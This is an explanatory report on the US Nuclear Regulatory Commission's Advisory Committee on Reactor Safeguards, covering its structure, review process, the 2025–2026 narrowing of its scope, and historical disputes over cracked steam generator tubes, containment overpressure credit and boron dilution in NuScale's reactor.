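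The NRC's web page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes the committee as independent of the NRC staff. The committee reports directly to the commissioners, so the Executive Director for Operations has no authority over it. But it relies on the agency for its budget and support staff, who are NRC employees. According to the NRC, these employees plan the meetings, arrange exchanges with applicants and the agency's reviewers, and prepare members for technical discussions.

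The figures that Bowen and colleagues collected for four fiscal years give an idea of the committee's size and workload.

| Fiscal year | Members | Support staff (full-time equivalent) | Full-committee meetings | Subcommittee meetings | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 14 | 33 | 10 | 61 | 30 |
| 2017 | 14 | 30 | 10 | 62 | 29 |
| 2020 | 10 | 25 | 12 | 43 | 30 |
| 2023 | 12 | 23 | 10 | 47 | 22 |

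The support staff shrank by about 30 percent in the nine years to 2023, well before President Trump ordered cuts to the committee.

### From the first meeting to the staff's reply

Members do much of their detailed questioning in subcommittees, which can start before the staff finish drafting their safety evaluation. The time they spend varies a lot with how new the design is. For example, Kairos Power obtained construction permits for two projects that use the same type of reactor. Subcommittee meetings took about 53 hours for the first, Hermes, and about 19 hours for the second, Hermes 2.

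According to Bowen and colleagues, the committee looks at the design from the top down, while the staff mostly check compliance with the regulations. In its review of NuScale's small reactor, the committee picked out several subjects that ran through many chapters of the staff's evaluation, including whether the valves in the emergency cooling system would work and whether the boron dissolved in the cooling water, which helps hold down the chain reaction, could become too dilute. A specialist who reviews a single chapter may be unable to spot problems that span several.

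The full committee meets about ten times a year. Once it has the staff's advanced draft, it hears from the staff and the applicant and prepares its letter. A member who knows the subject usually writes the first version, and the others revise it and vote. The letter gives the majority's view, but a member who disagrees can add comments under their own name, which the committee publishes with the letter.

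The committee does most of this work in public. The NRC announces meetings in the Federal Register and posts agendas, transcripts and slides. Members of the public can attend remotely and ask to make a statement, as people in Michigan did in September 2025 when the committee discussed restarting the Palisades plant. Over four recent fiscal years, about 55 percent of ACRS meetings were fully open. Another 38 percent had a closed portion, in which members could discuss a company's proprietary information, and 7 percent were closed throughout.

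If the committee recommends something, the staff publish a reply explaining what they will change or why they think no change is needed. For the eight projects that have received a combined construction and operating license since 2000, the reply came an average of 1.4 months after the letter. The staff then issue the final safety evaluation, which they can do quickly if the committee has recommended nothing. For Hermes 2, they issued it two days after the letter.

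### An example of a letter

On July 24, 2026, the committee wrote to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, about the agency's proposed overhaul of its reactor licensing rules. The letter, ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), opens with six numbered conclusions and recommendations. After some background, the committee describes and comments on the staff's proposal for each of five topics.

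The members supported the proposal "at a high level". They warned that the staff had made so many changes so quickly that the new rules might contradict each other, and asked the staff to look for such problems during the public comment period.

Many of the detailed comments concern gaps in the guidance that goes with the rules. One part of the proposal would sort reactors into two tiers, depending on whether the radiation dose at the edge of the site would be above or below 25 rem if nothing held back a release. To calculate the dose, a company would assume widespread equipment failure in a severe external event such as an earthquake or flood. The calculation would also help determine how severe an earthquake the plant's equipment must withstand.

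The committee pointed out that the guidance covered overheating after a loss of cooling but was less clear about a sudden surge in the chain reaction when the reactor fails to shut down. In some microreactors, such a surge could be much more harmful than a loss of cooling. The members suggested that the staff explain whether and how companies must consider this kind of accident. If a company could leave it out, its reactor might qualify for the lower tier based on a calculation that ignored its worst accident.

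They also questioned a statement that any reactor meeting the existing regulations has adequate defense in depth (several layers of protection in case one fails). The committee agreed that this was true of the large water-cooled reactors the regulations were written for, but saw no obvious reason to assume the same of reactors with new coolants and little operating history. It asked for guidance on assessing those reactors separately.

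The committee sometimes suggests looser requirements than the staff proposes. The staff had proposed simpler quality assurance requirements, but only for plants that repeat an earlier design. The members suggested that the NRC might reconsider that restriction and let the first plant of a design use the simpler requirements too.

The public could follow only part of the work behind this letter. The members wrote that they had benefited from several closed subcommittee sessions with the staff over the previous six months. The transcript of the July 8 meeting, NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), is 111 pages long, but the members had already discussed the topics with the staff in private.

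The letter does not explain why those sessions were closed. One possible reason is the February 2025 executive order that sends the NRC's draft rules to the White House for review. The order brought new limits on sharing drafts with the public, and Bowen and colleagues had warned in April that these limits might be incompatible with the committee's duty to meet in public.

### Advice that does not bind

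The ACRS can neither issue nor refuse a license, and the staff can finish their evaluation without its agreement. If the staff reject a recommendation, the commissioners decide and may side with the staff. The 1957 law would not have prevented the Fermi 1 permit, since the AEC could have published the committee's report and approved the reactor anyway.

Publishing the report would have made that approval harder to defend. The commissioners would have faced questions about why they were going ahead despite their own experts' doubts. Michigan labor unions, which challenged the permit and eventually lost, could have quoted the report.

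Publication also puts pressure on the staff. They know that independent experts will question their reasoning, often in front of the applicant and the public, so they have a good reason to fix weak points before the review. These corrections would not appear in the letter, so its recommendations probably understate the committee's influence.

A favorable letter, by contrast, makes approval easier for a decision-maker to defend. This is a problem if the members have softened their criticism. The Joint Committee's staff were probably right that making findings public would not lead experts to reverse them, but a member with a serious but uncertain doubt might still word it more mildly. Separate comments help because one member can state a doubt without having to persuade the rest.

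The pressure also depends on the commissioners paying attention to the letter. They had the Kemmerer letter in the record when they considered the permit. Without the old mandatory hearing, they now have one fewer occasion to ask about a disagreement between the committee and the staff.

### How a letter differs from a staff objection

| | ACRS letter | Non-concurrence | Differing Professional Opinion |
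|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the issue | Outside experts whom the Commission appoints | An employee who worked on the document | Any employee, or a contractor on a matter connected with their work |
| Who chooses the issue | The committee, within its permitted scope | The employee | The employee, who then agrees a summary with the panel |
| Timing | Usually before the final safety evaluation | While the document is a draft | After the NRC has adopted the position |
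| Knowledge of the case | The application, the draft evaluation and what people present at meetings | Often months of direct work | Varies, but the panel can examine records and interview people |
| Who responds | The staff, and the commissioners if there is a disagreement | The senior executive above the signer | The head of the responsible office, or a deputy |
| Publication | Required by law, except for classified material | Management decides | Management decides |

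Committee members have much less to fear from speaking up than the employees in the NRC's surveys. No NRC supervisor rates their work or promotes them, and for most of them the committee is not their main job. The Commission does decide whether to reappoint them, so they are not completely independent of the agency. They also don't have to accuse a colleague of a mistake, because the Commission appointed them to criticize the staff's work.

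Committee members know less about each case, though. The engineer in the Kemmerer example might have spent a year on the heat exchangers where sodium and salt could meet. A committee member, with only 130 days a year for all the reactors and rules before the committee, might have spent a few hours on them. If the staff and the company both left a troubling calculation out of their presentations, the members might not know to ask for it.

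The engineer could help close that gap by describing an open non-concurrence at an ACRS meeting or by contacting a member directly. The committee could then ask about the calculation in public and put the question in its letter, without having to rule on whether the employee or the manager was right. This works only if the subject is on the committee's agenda.

### Which reviews are no longer automatic

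By November 2025, in response to Executive Order 14300, the NRC was stating in its meeting notices that the ACRS would focus its licensing reviews on "truly novel and noteworthy" issues and do other work only as the Commission directed. The agency's web page about the committee used the phrase "unique, novel and noteworthy".

Trump had written "truly novel *or* noteworthy", which is a wider test. Cracks in the steam generator tubes of an old plant are familiar but can still be serious, so they could pass Trump's test and fail the NRC's version. The committee doesn't seem to have applied the NRC's wording that strictly. It discussed cracked tubes, among other concerns, at the Palisades meeting more than three months after the order.

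Trump did not specify who decides whether an issue is novel. The committee's guidelines include a flowchart for judging novelty, which the committee used in July 2026 to decide which parts of the licensing overhaul to examine.

The NRC also began to skip ACRS reviews of license renewals, which its regulations still required. By July 2025, it had approved 89 renewals, and the ACRS had reviewed each application. The agency then exempted the renewals of the Perry plant in Ohio and the Clinton plant in Illinois from review, citing the executive order. Bowen and colleagues saw a reasonable case for ending automatic reviews of renewals, but thought the NRC should change the regulation rather than keep exempting itself from it.

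The NRC announced that change on November 12, 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) carries the agency's statement, in which Nieh said the rule would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most". Chairman Greg Halnon said the rule reflected the committee's mission. In the statement, the NRC restored Trump's "or" and listed emerging safety issues among the subjects the committee could review.

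Under the rule, according to Gayed, several kinds of review would stop being automatic:

- Renewals of reactor operating licenses. Gayed puts the number of upcoming applications at 85.
- Renewals of early site permits, which approve a location before a company applies to build there, and of approvals for standard designs and factory-built reactors.
- The review of the NRC's safety research program every three years.
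- General safety studies that the committee starts on its own initiative, which would now need the Commission's approval.

The Commission could still ask for the committee's advice on an unusual renewal. The committee would review a factory-built reactor's design when the company applied for a manufacturing license. Later applications to install the reactor at particular sites would not reopen settled questions.

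The rule would also put some subjects outside the committee's scope, including physical security, mock attacks on plants, routine radiation protection and emergency planning beyond the site. Losing emergency planning would be notable because a 1966 ACRS report on it eventually led to the minimum requirements that plants must now meet. The committee's power to start a study may matter even more. It now has that power under the NRC's regulations, and the Commission must respond within 90 days if a study leads the committee to recommend a new rule. The change would let the commissioners prevent a study of a problem they would prefer to leave alone.

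The committee would still have to review and report on every application for a construction permit or operating license for a commercial power reactor, as the Atomic Energy Act requires. When TerraPower applies to operate Kemmerer, for example, the members will be able to return to sodium fires and safety margins, which they listed in 2025.

The rule is due to take effect in February 2027. The NRC issued it as a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage because the agency expects no serious objection. If significant adverse comments force the NRC to withdraw the rule, the old regulations will stay in place, but the committee may not go back to its old workload. It had already narrowed its reviews in response to the executive order, and the NRC has shown with Perry and Clinton that it is willing to grant exemptions.

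## What the committee's letters have changed

The ACRS cannot order a company to change a reactor, but companies have sometimes made the changes it asked for. Bowen and colleagues give two early examples. In 1959, the committee reviewed a plant at Piqua, Ohio, that would be cooled by an organic liquid. The members could not consider the new design "without undue public hazard" unless the plant had a more substantial containment, and the applicant agreed to provide one. In 1964, while reviewing the Connecticut Yankee plant, they raised concerns that an accident might eject a control rod from the core. Control rods absorb neutrons and limit the chain reaction, so suddenly losing one would cause a surge of power. Designers of large water-cooled reactors then made changes to prevent this.

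The committee's later disputes were often about plants that companies had already built, or about a design they were using for several plants under construction. By then, changes were much more expensive.

### Emergency cooling in the 1960s

When a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, so emergency systems have to get more water to the core quickly. The fuel sits in thin metal tubes, called cladding, which can swell and burst as they get hotter. Engineers in the 1960s had to predict how well emergency water would cool fuel in swollen or burst tubes.

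On March 14, 1967, the committee wrote to the AEC about two reactors planned for Browns Ferry in Alabama. It wanted more calculations and experiments to show that one of the designers' models was conservative enough for the proposed power levels. It considered some of its questions important for all large water-cooled reactors.

In a later letter, which the NRC has put online, the members raised the same matters about two similar reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They also questioned the system that would inject water while the reactor was still at high pressure. Predictions of its performance were extrapolated from existing heat transfer data, and the members asked for experiments or other studies to confirm that the system would work. They left the review of the results to the AEC's staff.

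General Electric was still proposing a program of experiments on the fuel in April 1968, 13 months after the Browns Ferry letter. The committee had identified the missing evidence early, but companies were repeating the design before anyone had finished testing it. Because the members had left the Peach Bottom results to the staff, they might never have heard if those results were late or disappointing.

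Delaying every plant until the tests were complete would have been expensive, and the members may have had good reason to expect favorable results. But each plant that went ahead before then raised the cost of acting on an unfavorable result.

### Cracked steam generator tubes

The committee has also judged a dispute between an NRC employee and the rest of the staff. In December 1991, Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer in the agency's research office, objected to letting reactors run with cracked steam generator tubes. The case was still open in 2000, when the agency asked the committee to review it. The committee published its findings in March 2001 in *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria*.

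In a pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps the water that cools the core from boiling. This water flows through thin metal tubes in the steam generators and heats separate water outside them, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. The tube walls make up more than half of the surface that holds in the reactor's cooling water. A leak from most other parts of the system would stay inside the containment building, but a leak from a tube enters the steam system, where radioactive water can escape outdoors through a broken pipe or a stuck valve. There had been about 11 tube ruptures worldwide in reactors of Western design, the latest at Indian Point in New York in February 2000.

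Plant owners had to repair or plug any tube that had lost more than 40 percent of its wall thickness. That rule suited an older kind of corrosion, which thinned the wall evenly. By the 1990s the main worry was narrow, irregular cracks, many of them hidden where the tubes passed through steel support plates. Inspectors looked for cracks by inducing an electric current in the metal and measuring a voltage. They could detect most of the larger cracks but could not reliably measure their depth. To be sure of obeying the 40 percent rule, an owner would have had to repair or plug every tube with any sign of a crack, which at some plants meant thousands of tubes.

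Companies tested cracked tubes that they had taken out of service and found that those with low voltage signals tended to be hard to burst and unlikely to leak. They therefore proposed using the voltage to decide which tubes to keep. In 1995 the NRC agreed to let a tube with a crack at a support plate stay in service if its signal was below 1 volt for tubes three-quarters of an inch wide, or below 2 volts for tubes seven-eighths of an inch wide.

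Hopenfeld worried about how cracked tubes would behave if a main steam pipe broke outside the containment. The pressure outside the tubes would fall sharply, while the water inside them kept pushing on the cracks. Emergency pumps would draw on a storage tank to replace the lost water. They could reuse water that leaked into the containment, but not water that escaped through the tubes and the broken pipe. The operators would have to lower the reactor's pressure and slow the pumps before the tank ran dry. If they failed, the core could melt, and radioactive material could escape outdoors through the same path.

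The staff expected such leaks to stay below 100 gallons per minute in most cases. Hopenfeld thought the flow could be more than ten times what the staff's methods predicted, because the break would shake the tubes violently and damage many of them at once. He put the chance of a steam pipe breaking at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year and assumed the operators would almost certainly fail, so he put the chance of a release that bypassed the containment at about the same. Hopenfeld (1992), in *A New Generic Issue*, had given the same figure for a core melt of this kind. The staff assumed operators would fail about once in 1,000 times, and their estimate of the overall risk was about 140 times lower than his.

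#### How the committee became the panel

William Travers, then the Executive Director for Operations, tried to set up an ordinary DPO panel of NRC employees. He could not find people who were both suitable and acceptable to Hopenfeld, so in July 2000 he asked the ACRS to take the panel's place.

The committee was independent of the staff, but it had already taken positions on the subject in four letters since 1994. Thomas Kress, who signed three of them as chairman, was among the members who heard the case. Hopenfeld did not object to the committee acting as the panel, though he had some concerns about its earlier decisions. The members promised to minimize the influence of those decisions.

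Four committee members and a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology formed the subcommittee. In October 2000 they spent a day with Hopenfeld and a colleague, R. Spence, and two days with the staff. Spence described two occasions when reactor systems suddenly lost pressure, with sonic booms and violent shaking, during tests before the plants opened. The members found this a plausible reason to think that a real break could damage the tubes and distract the operators.

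#### Which points the committee upheld

The subcommittee rejected Hopenfeld's main conclusion. It found that the voltage limits were conservative and that plants could operate safely with small flaws in their tubes if they managed the risk properly. It also accepted the staff's estimate of operator error for accidents in which only one tube breaks. But it agreed with him that the staff's analysis had serious gaps.

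| Hopenfeld's argument | The subcommittee's view in 2001 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A steam pipe break could shake the tubes and their support plates and cause more damage | Plausible; the staff had no defensible analysis | NRC studies found the extra forces to be low, and the ACRS agreed to close the item |
| A jet of water from one cracked tube could cut through its neighbors | Unlikely, but the staff should finish their tests | The tests supported the staff |
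| Tubes could fail early in a severe accident that began elsewhere in the plant | The staff had not shown that the tubes would survive | The committee and the staff were still discussing it in November 2004 |
| The staff used an unsound estimate of how much radioactive iodine would enter the water | Largely correct; the data did not support the staff's fixed multiplier of 500 | The committee doubted that the staff had accepted its advice |

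The full committee endorsed the report in February 2001, and Travers closed the DPO on March 5. He relied on the finding that the voltage limits could protect the public, the committee's view that no immediate action was necessary, and the staff's promise of a plan to deal with the committee's recommendations. ACRS's *NRC Action Plan to Address the Differing Professional Opinion Issues* (2001) judged the 11-part plan adequate but warned that the work on steam pipe breaks depended too heavily on computer models. The committee wanted the staff to check the models against experiments.

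The NRC concluded that the shaking would not cause more leaks or ruptures than the pressure difference alone. In May 2004 the ACRS accepted this, but asked for a further check of how firmly corrosion had locked old tubes to their support plates. Hopenfeld was right that the staff lacked important evidence when they approved the voltage limits, though he was apparently wrong about what it would show. The agency settled the question roughly nine years after adopting the limits.

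On some points the committee and the staff never agreed. NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issue 163*, a staff report from 2009, explains that voltage was a poor guide to how fast the wider tubes would leak. The committee thought the staff should stop using it to predict leakage. The staff kept using it because they considered their other assumptions cautious enough to compensate, and the committee accepted that the 2-volt limit was still conservative. The committee also pointed out that cracks grow slowly until they join and can then grow very fast, whereas the staff assumed steady growth. The committee wanted to keep this item open until researchers had made progress on a better model. The Executive Director for Operations closed it anyway, relying on the staff's practice of comparing predictions with the results of each inspection.

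The agency changed its rules on tubes more than it changed its answer to Hopenfeld. The old rules specified how many tubes owners had to inspect and which ones to plug, but an owner could follow them and still have dangerously weak tubes. The new rules require owners to show that each tube could withstand three times the normal pressure difference across its wall and 1.4 times the difference in an accident. NRC's *Issue 163* records that these requirements were in place at every US pressurized water reactor by September 30, 2007. The agency used them to close the safety issue it had opened in 1992 because of Hopenfeld's objection. He deserves only part of the credit, because companies had adopted the requirements voluntarily after years of work by the staff and the industry, and the staff did not write them specifically to answer him.

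By 2009 the dispute mattered less in practice because only three reactors still had permission to use the voltage limits. The NRC had approved the limits for 27 reactors, but many owners had since replaced their steam generators.

### Counting on pressure inside the containment

In another long dispute, the committee was one of the parties, and the commissioners had to choose between its advice and the staff's.

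After a pipe breaks, emergency pumps draw hot water from a pool or sump at the bottom of the containment. Hot water boils easily at low pressure, so if the pressure at a pump's inlet falls too low, bubbles form and collapse inside the pump, which engineers call cavitation. The pump may then move less water or stop working. As the Union of Concerned Scientists (2004) explains, the weight of the water above the pump helps keep the pressure up. So do the air and steam pressing down on the water's surface, and steam from the accident raises that pressure as it fills the sealed building.

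The dispute was about whether a company could count this extra pressure when calculating whether its pumps would work. At many plants, the pumps passed only if the pressure was counted. The committee objected because the containment building is supposed to protect the public if the core melts. If the pumps need the pressure inside the building, a large enough leak could stop them and cause the core to melt, leaving the leaking building as the last barrier.

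The committee first won this argument in November 1970, when the AEC followed its recommendation and instructed companies in new guidance to use the pressure from before the accident. But the agency did not apply the guidance to plants it had already licensed on the other basis, and the staff allowed more exceptions over the years. In a 1997 letter on the NRC's website, the committee told the staff that it "remains concerned", and that December it sent the chairman *Credit for Containment Overpressure* (1997). In 2005 it advised the staff to allow such exceptions only selectively.

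*Use of Containment Accident Pressure* (Borchardt, 2011), a paper by the Executive Director for Operations, reports that 79 of the 104 operating reactors did not meet the 1970 guidance as of January 2011. The question had become more urgent because companies wanted to run their reactors at higher power. More power means more heat after a shutdown, hotter water in the pool and a smaller margin for the pumps. Two applications were on hold while the staff and the committee argued.

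#### Where the two sides disagreed

They had settled part of the dispute by then. In March 2009 the committee had advised that a company relying on more than a small amount of the pressure, for more than a limited time, should account explicitly for the uncertainties. The staff consulted two pump experts and wrote guidance on how to do so. The committee called the guidance an improvement. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which needed the extra pressure for its plans at Browns Ferry, didn't wait for the guidance. TVA's *Browns Ferry* compares the plant's approach with the advice in the committee's letter.

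Borchardt set out three questions that remained.

| Question | The committee's position | The staff's position |
|---|---|---|
| Should emergency cooling be independent of the containment? | Yes; this is a basic part of having several layers of protection | It is desirable, but NRC regulations do not require it |
| Should each plant calculate the added risk? | Yes, including the risk from fires, earthquakes and operator errors | The NRC had no grounds to demand this, and a general study had found a very small risk |
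| Should a company first show that it cannot practically change its equipment? | Yes | No; the staff judge whether a proposal is safe, and the company chooses how to meet the rules |

The staff also had a reasonable technical argument. Companies build containments to leak very little, and they test them regularly. Other safety calculations already assume that the building stays intact, so it may seem inconsistent to reject the same assumption for the pumps. Inspectors had found corrosion in several containments over the previous 25 years, sometimes through the steel liner, but none of the recent cases had stopped a containment from working.

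The general study was less reassuring than it looked because it covered one type of boiling water reactor and left out earthquakes, fires and operator actions that could affect the pressure. An earthquake might break a pipe and open a leak in the containment at the same time, and the study gives no estimate of how likely that is.

#### The commissioners' decision

The commissioners sided with the staff by four votes to one, and NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011), dated March 15, gives their reasons. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted for the committee's approach. He quoted its view that relying on the pressure was "a serious compromise of the independence of the prevention and mitigation functions", and would have allowed companies to rely on it only if they showed that the risk at their own plants was small.

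George Apostolakis, who had chaired the ACRS ten years earlier, wrote the fullest argument against the committee. He pointed out that the Commission's definition of defense in depth called for successive protective measures but did not require them to be independent. He thought the essential thing was a reasonable balance between preventing a meltdown, keeping the containment intact and limiting the harm from a release. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about whether that balance was preserved in this case, and asked the staff to word their guidance more precisely. The other three commissioners in the majority agreed with his analysis.

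William Magwood also voted with the staff, but thought the committee had found real gaps in the agency's knowledge. He noted that the NRC had never done a comprehensive study of how older boiling water reactor containments might leak during earthquakes or fires, or after operator actions. He recommended one, along with more work on how pumps perform when they cavitate. William Ostendorff said the committee's criticism had made the staff look harder at the uncertainties.

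The majority could defend its decision because many plants had used the extra pressure for decades and nobody had shown that the practice made them unsafe. But the commissioners approved the practice before anyone had studied the combinations of failures that worried the committee most. A short delay for that work might have been worthwhile, although Magwood complained that the question had already taken too long to reach the commissioners.

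The ruling also made it harder for the committee to raise the subject again. In 2014 the ACRS wrote that the staff had cited the 2011 decision when rejecting similar advice on a new design, the US-APWR. Choosing different pumps usually costs less for a new design than for a working plant, so the advice should have been easier to follow for the US-APWR.

Even so, some companies later stopped relying on the pressure. The agenda in ACRS's *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant, Units 1, 2, and 3 Extended Power Uprate* (2017) includes a TVA presentation on ending that reliance at Browns Ferry. Exelon referred to the same change in its application to raise the power at Peach Bottom. These are the two plants whose emergency cooling had concerned the committee in the 1960s. The companies may have wanted to avoid another argument with the committee, or may have found it simpler to improve their margins than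 to do the extra calculations.

### Diluted boron in the NuScale reactor

In 2020 the committee got quicker results from NuScale, a company whose small reactor still existed only as a design. In an accident, the reactor cools itself without pumps. Valves open and let steam from the reactor into a surrounding steel vessel, where it condenses on the cold wall and flows back as water.

When the cooling water boils, most of its neutron-absorbing boron stays behind, so the water that condenses from the steam contains very little. This diluted water collects in the downcomer, the outer channel that carries water down to the bottom of the core. If enough of it entered the core at once, the chain reaction could start again.

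According to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*, a committee review in March 2020 pointed out that the returning water might contain too little boron, and NuScale then changed the design to add more. The committee can't take all the credit for spotting the danger, because NuScale was already studying the problem when it met an ACRS subcommittee from March 2 to 4. NuScale's slides for that meeting, *Resolution of Chapter 15 Phase 2 Open Items* (2020), cover both the movement of boron and a possible return to power.

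At a meeting in April, committee member José March-Leuba objected that the change would work only if ten valves all operated correctly, and called them "10 single failure points". The committee wrote to the staff about boron on April 29 and received a reply on May 22, according to NRC's *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports* (2020).

On June 3, NuScale presented further changes to the full committee. It had changed the conditions under which the emergency valves would open and the design of holes in the riser, the central channel above the core. The holes could let water with more boron flow into the downcomer. In a letter that month, the ACRS still declined to reach a final conclusion on the reactor's safety until satisfied that the boron problem was resolved.

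#### The staff objection

By then, the main question was what the operators would do after the emergency valves opened. They might add water to recover the plant, which could push the diluted water into the core. An NRC employee argued in the agency's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation* that the June changes did not deal with this, and that NuScale needed to change the design further to avoid catastrophic core damage.

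The NRC expert who responded to the resulting non-concurrence agreed that the water level would sit below the holes in the riser after the valves opened, so the water in the downcomer would gradually become diluted. But NuScale had calculated how far the dilution would go over the 72 hours that the safety analysis had to cover, and how various disturbances would affect it, and the staff had reviewed the results. The two sides still disagreed about whether the reactor could cope with the consequences.

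On July 29, the committee supported approval of the staff's safety evaluation. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* quotes the committee's finding of reasonable assurance that a company could build and operate the reactor without undue risk to the public. The committee also listed several unfinished items that might matter for safety, including a way for operators to recover the plant without restarting the reaction, and asked to review them later.

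On August 25, the staff answered the committee's separate letter on boron. In an October paper that the NRC released, March-Leuba described several ways recovery could go wrong. For example, operators might be able to add boron-rich water only to the riser. As the level rose, some of this water would flow to the bottom of the downcomer, but pockets of diluted water might remain around the steam generator. These pockets could reach the core once water began circulating through the whole reactor again. March-Leuba thought more analysis was needed to rule out a return to power in this case. The committee discussed the staff's reply in a letter of November 4, ACRS (2020), which lists March-Leuba's paper among its references.

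NuScale changed its design while the committee was questioning it, but the committee supported approval before anyone had settled how operators should recover the plant. That was a reasonable compromise if the NRC resolved the question before a reactor ran. The members also protected themselves better than they had in the Peach Bottom letter, because this time they asked to see the unfinished work themselves.

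### Long Mott and the narrower scope

The committee's report of October 16, 2026, on the Long Mott plant in Texas is a recent example of its work after Executive Order 14300. Long Mott Energy wants to build four gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors to supply electricity and steam to Dow's Seadrift chemical works. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026) describes the committee's task as reviewing the "unique, novel, and noteworthy topics affecting the safety case", which is the agency's own, narrower version of the test in Trump's order.

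The staff completed their evaluation in the same month as the committee's report and recommended the permit. They used information that the company had submitted through September, so any change the company made in response to the report would have come too late for the evaluation. The members could still have influenced the design through earlier questions, and the staff could have revised their reasoning after reading the report, though the staff had at most 15 days to do so. The staff also finished the Kemmerer evaluation 15 days after the committee's letter in 2025, and on schedules like these the committee has to influence an applicant mostly before it writes its letter.

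The narrower scope probably matters less for a gas-cooled reactor, which has many unfamiliar features, than for ordinary equipment such as the pumps in the containment dispute. But the NuScale case suggests that it can be hard to tell what is new. Engineers had known about boron dilution in pressurized water reactors for years, and March-Leuba recommended an existing survey of the problem as a guide. The new element was that NuScale's cooling system could separate water from boron and then return the diluted water to the core. Someone choosing topics from a list of headings could easily have classed boron dilution as familiar.

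### Changes that companies made in advance

Nobody knows how many design changes applicants have made because they expected the committee's questions. A company might strengthen a containment or choose a different pump before it files anything, and the committee would then have nothing to criticize. At least one company, TVA, took a letter seriously enough to compare its Browns Ferry plans with the committee's advice. Even there, the committee's influence is hard to separate from that of the NRC staff, who could refuse TVA's request.

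To measure the effect, a researcher would need early versions of a design and an honest account of why the engineers changed it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep both private, and the engineers might not remember whether the committee, the staff or their own test results prompted a change. Comparing reviewed reactors with unreviewed ones would be no easier, because since 1957 the law has required the committee to review every commercial power reactor.

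The unseen effect could also be harmful. A company might drop a sound but unfamiliar idea because it would take too long to explain, or add equipment that does little for safety because it expects a committee member to ask about it. Those decisions would not appear in the committee's letters either.

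## Delay, cost and the case for narrowing the channels

The main complaint about the ACRS and the staff dissent processes is that they take too much time for what they add. In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, called the committee's reviews "lengthy" and "often redundant" with the staff's own, as Bowen and colleagues report. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, made a broader case for speed at an energy conference in June 2026, where he argued that soaring demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster, as Acharya reported in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (2026). A company has to pay its engineers and lenders while the NRC deliberates, and its future customers have to get their electricity from somewhere else.

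### Is anyone waiting for the committee's letter?

In an April 2026 Columbia University study, Bowen and colleagues checked the complaint against 16 approvals the NRC has issued since 2000. They measured the time between the staff's advanced draft of the safety evaluation and the committee's letter.

| Approval | Cases | Total time | Draft to letter | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permits | 6 | 45 months on average | 2.4 months | 5.3% |
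| Combined construction and operating licenses | 8 | 85 months on average | 2.5 months | 2.9% |
| Hermes construction permit | 1 | About 24 months | 3.1 months | 12.7% |
| Hermes 2 construction permit | 1 | About 14 months | 1.4 months | 9.8% |

After averaging the two construction permits, they put the committee's share at about 3 to 11 percent.

Even this may overstate the delay, because the committee's review holds up a license only if it is on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finish date. A reactor's environmental review runs separately from the safety evaluation, and the last stage of licensing cannot start until both are complete. If the environmental review finishes last, a slightly later letter from the committee does not delay the license.

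The staff also need time to finish their evaluation after the letter, whether or not the committee has asked for anything. Among the early site permits, the committee recommended action only for Grand Gulf in Mississippi, where it wanted the staff to be more explicit about the danger of explosions from accidents on the river. The staff took 3.7 months to finish that evaluation. They took 5.2 months for the Clinton site, where the committee had recommended nothing. The combined licenses show the same thing. The staff needed 7.6 months after a letter with no recommendations on the William States Lee project, and 1.9 months after one that raised four issues about Fermi 3. (Bowen and colleagues give 10.9 months as the average for this step, but the eight figures they list average only 4.3.)

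But the measure leaves out work done before the advanced draft. The South Texas project went through 22 subcommittee meetings, and the committee wrote an interim letter on an earlier draft. The staff may also spend longer on a draft when they know the committee will question them about it.

The percentages are also less reassuring than the number of months, because a long total makes the committee's share look small. The combined licenses took seven years on average, partly because of the applicants. At North Anna in Virginia, for example, the utility switched to a different reactor design in 2010 and switched back in 2013. If the NRC has only 18 months, the same two and a half months would be 14 percent of the total.

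But the committee can work faster than that when it is familiar with a design or starts early, as it did with Hermes 2 and Kemmerer. The NRC could also let the staff finish its evaluation before the letter arrives. The law doesn't require the staff to wait, and for some license renewals the committee reported after the final evaluation. That would save time, but staff who have already published their conclusions will probably be less willing to change them.

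### What the reviews cost

The committee cost $5.4 million in fiscal year 2023. About 73 percent of that went to its support staff and 15 percent to the members. Over the four years that Bowen and colleagues examined, the average cost per report was between $183,000 and $245,000. The work per report varies widely, since a single technical method may need two meetings and a whole reactor design may need dozens.

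It also leaves out the hours that applicants and NRC staff spend preparing for the committee and answering it. Bowen and colleagues think those hours may cost as much as the committee itself, or more. The NRC bills applicants for its staff's time, but it told the researchers it did not have enough detail to say how much of that time went to the committee. Companies that complain about the burden may therefore be right about the cost, but neither they nor their critics can prove their case from public data.

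The committee reported that in 2023 the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85 percent of its recommendations in full and the rest in part. That suggests the staff found the advice useful, though they may also accept small requests because arguing would take longer.

### Former officials on staff objections

Lutz and Cole (2025) make a similar case about non-concurrences and DPOs in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*. They wrote it for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which held a closed workshop for former NRC employees in June 2025 and interviewed others who could not attend. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

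No current NRC employees took part in the workshop. Lutz and Cole list 26 positions that the participants had held at the agency. Five were commissioner positions and 15 were management positions, including four as Executive Director for Operations. Only one was simply "engineer". The workshop therefore drew mostly on people who had received objections, and Harrison had found in 2018 that such people worried more about efficiency than those who filed objections.

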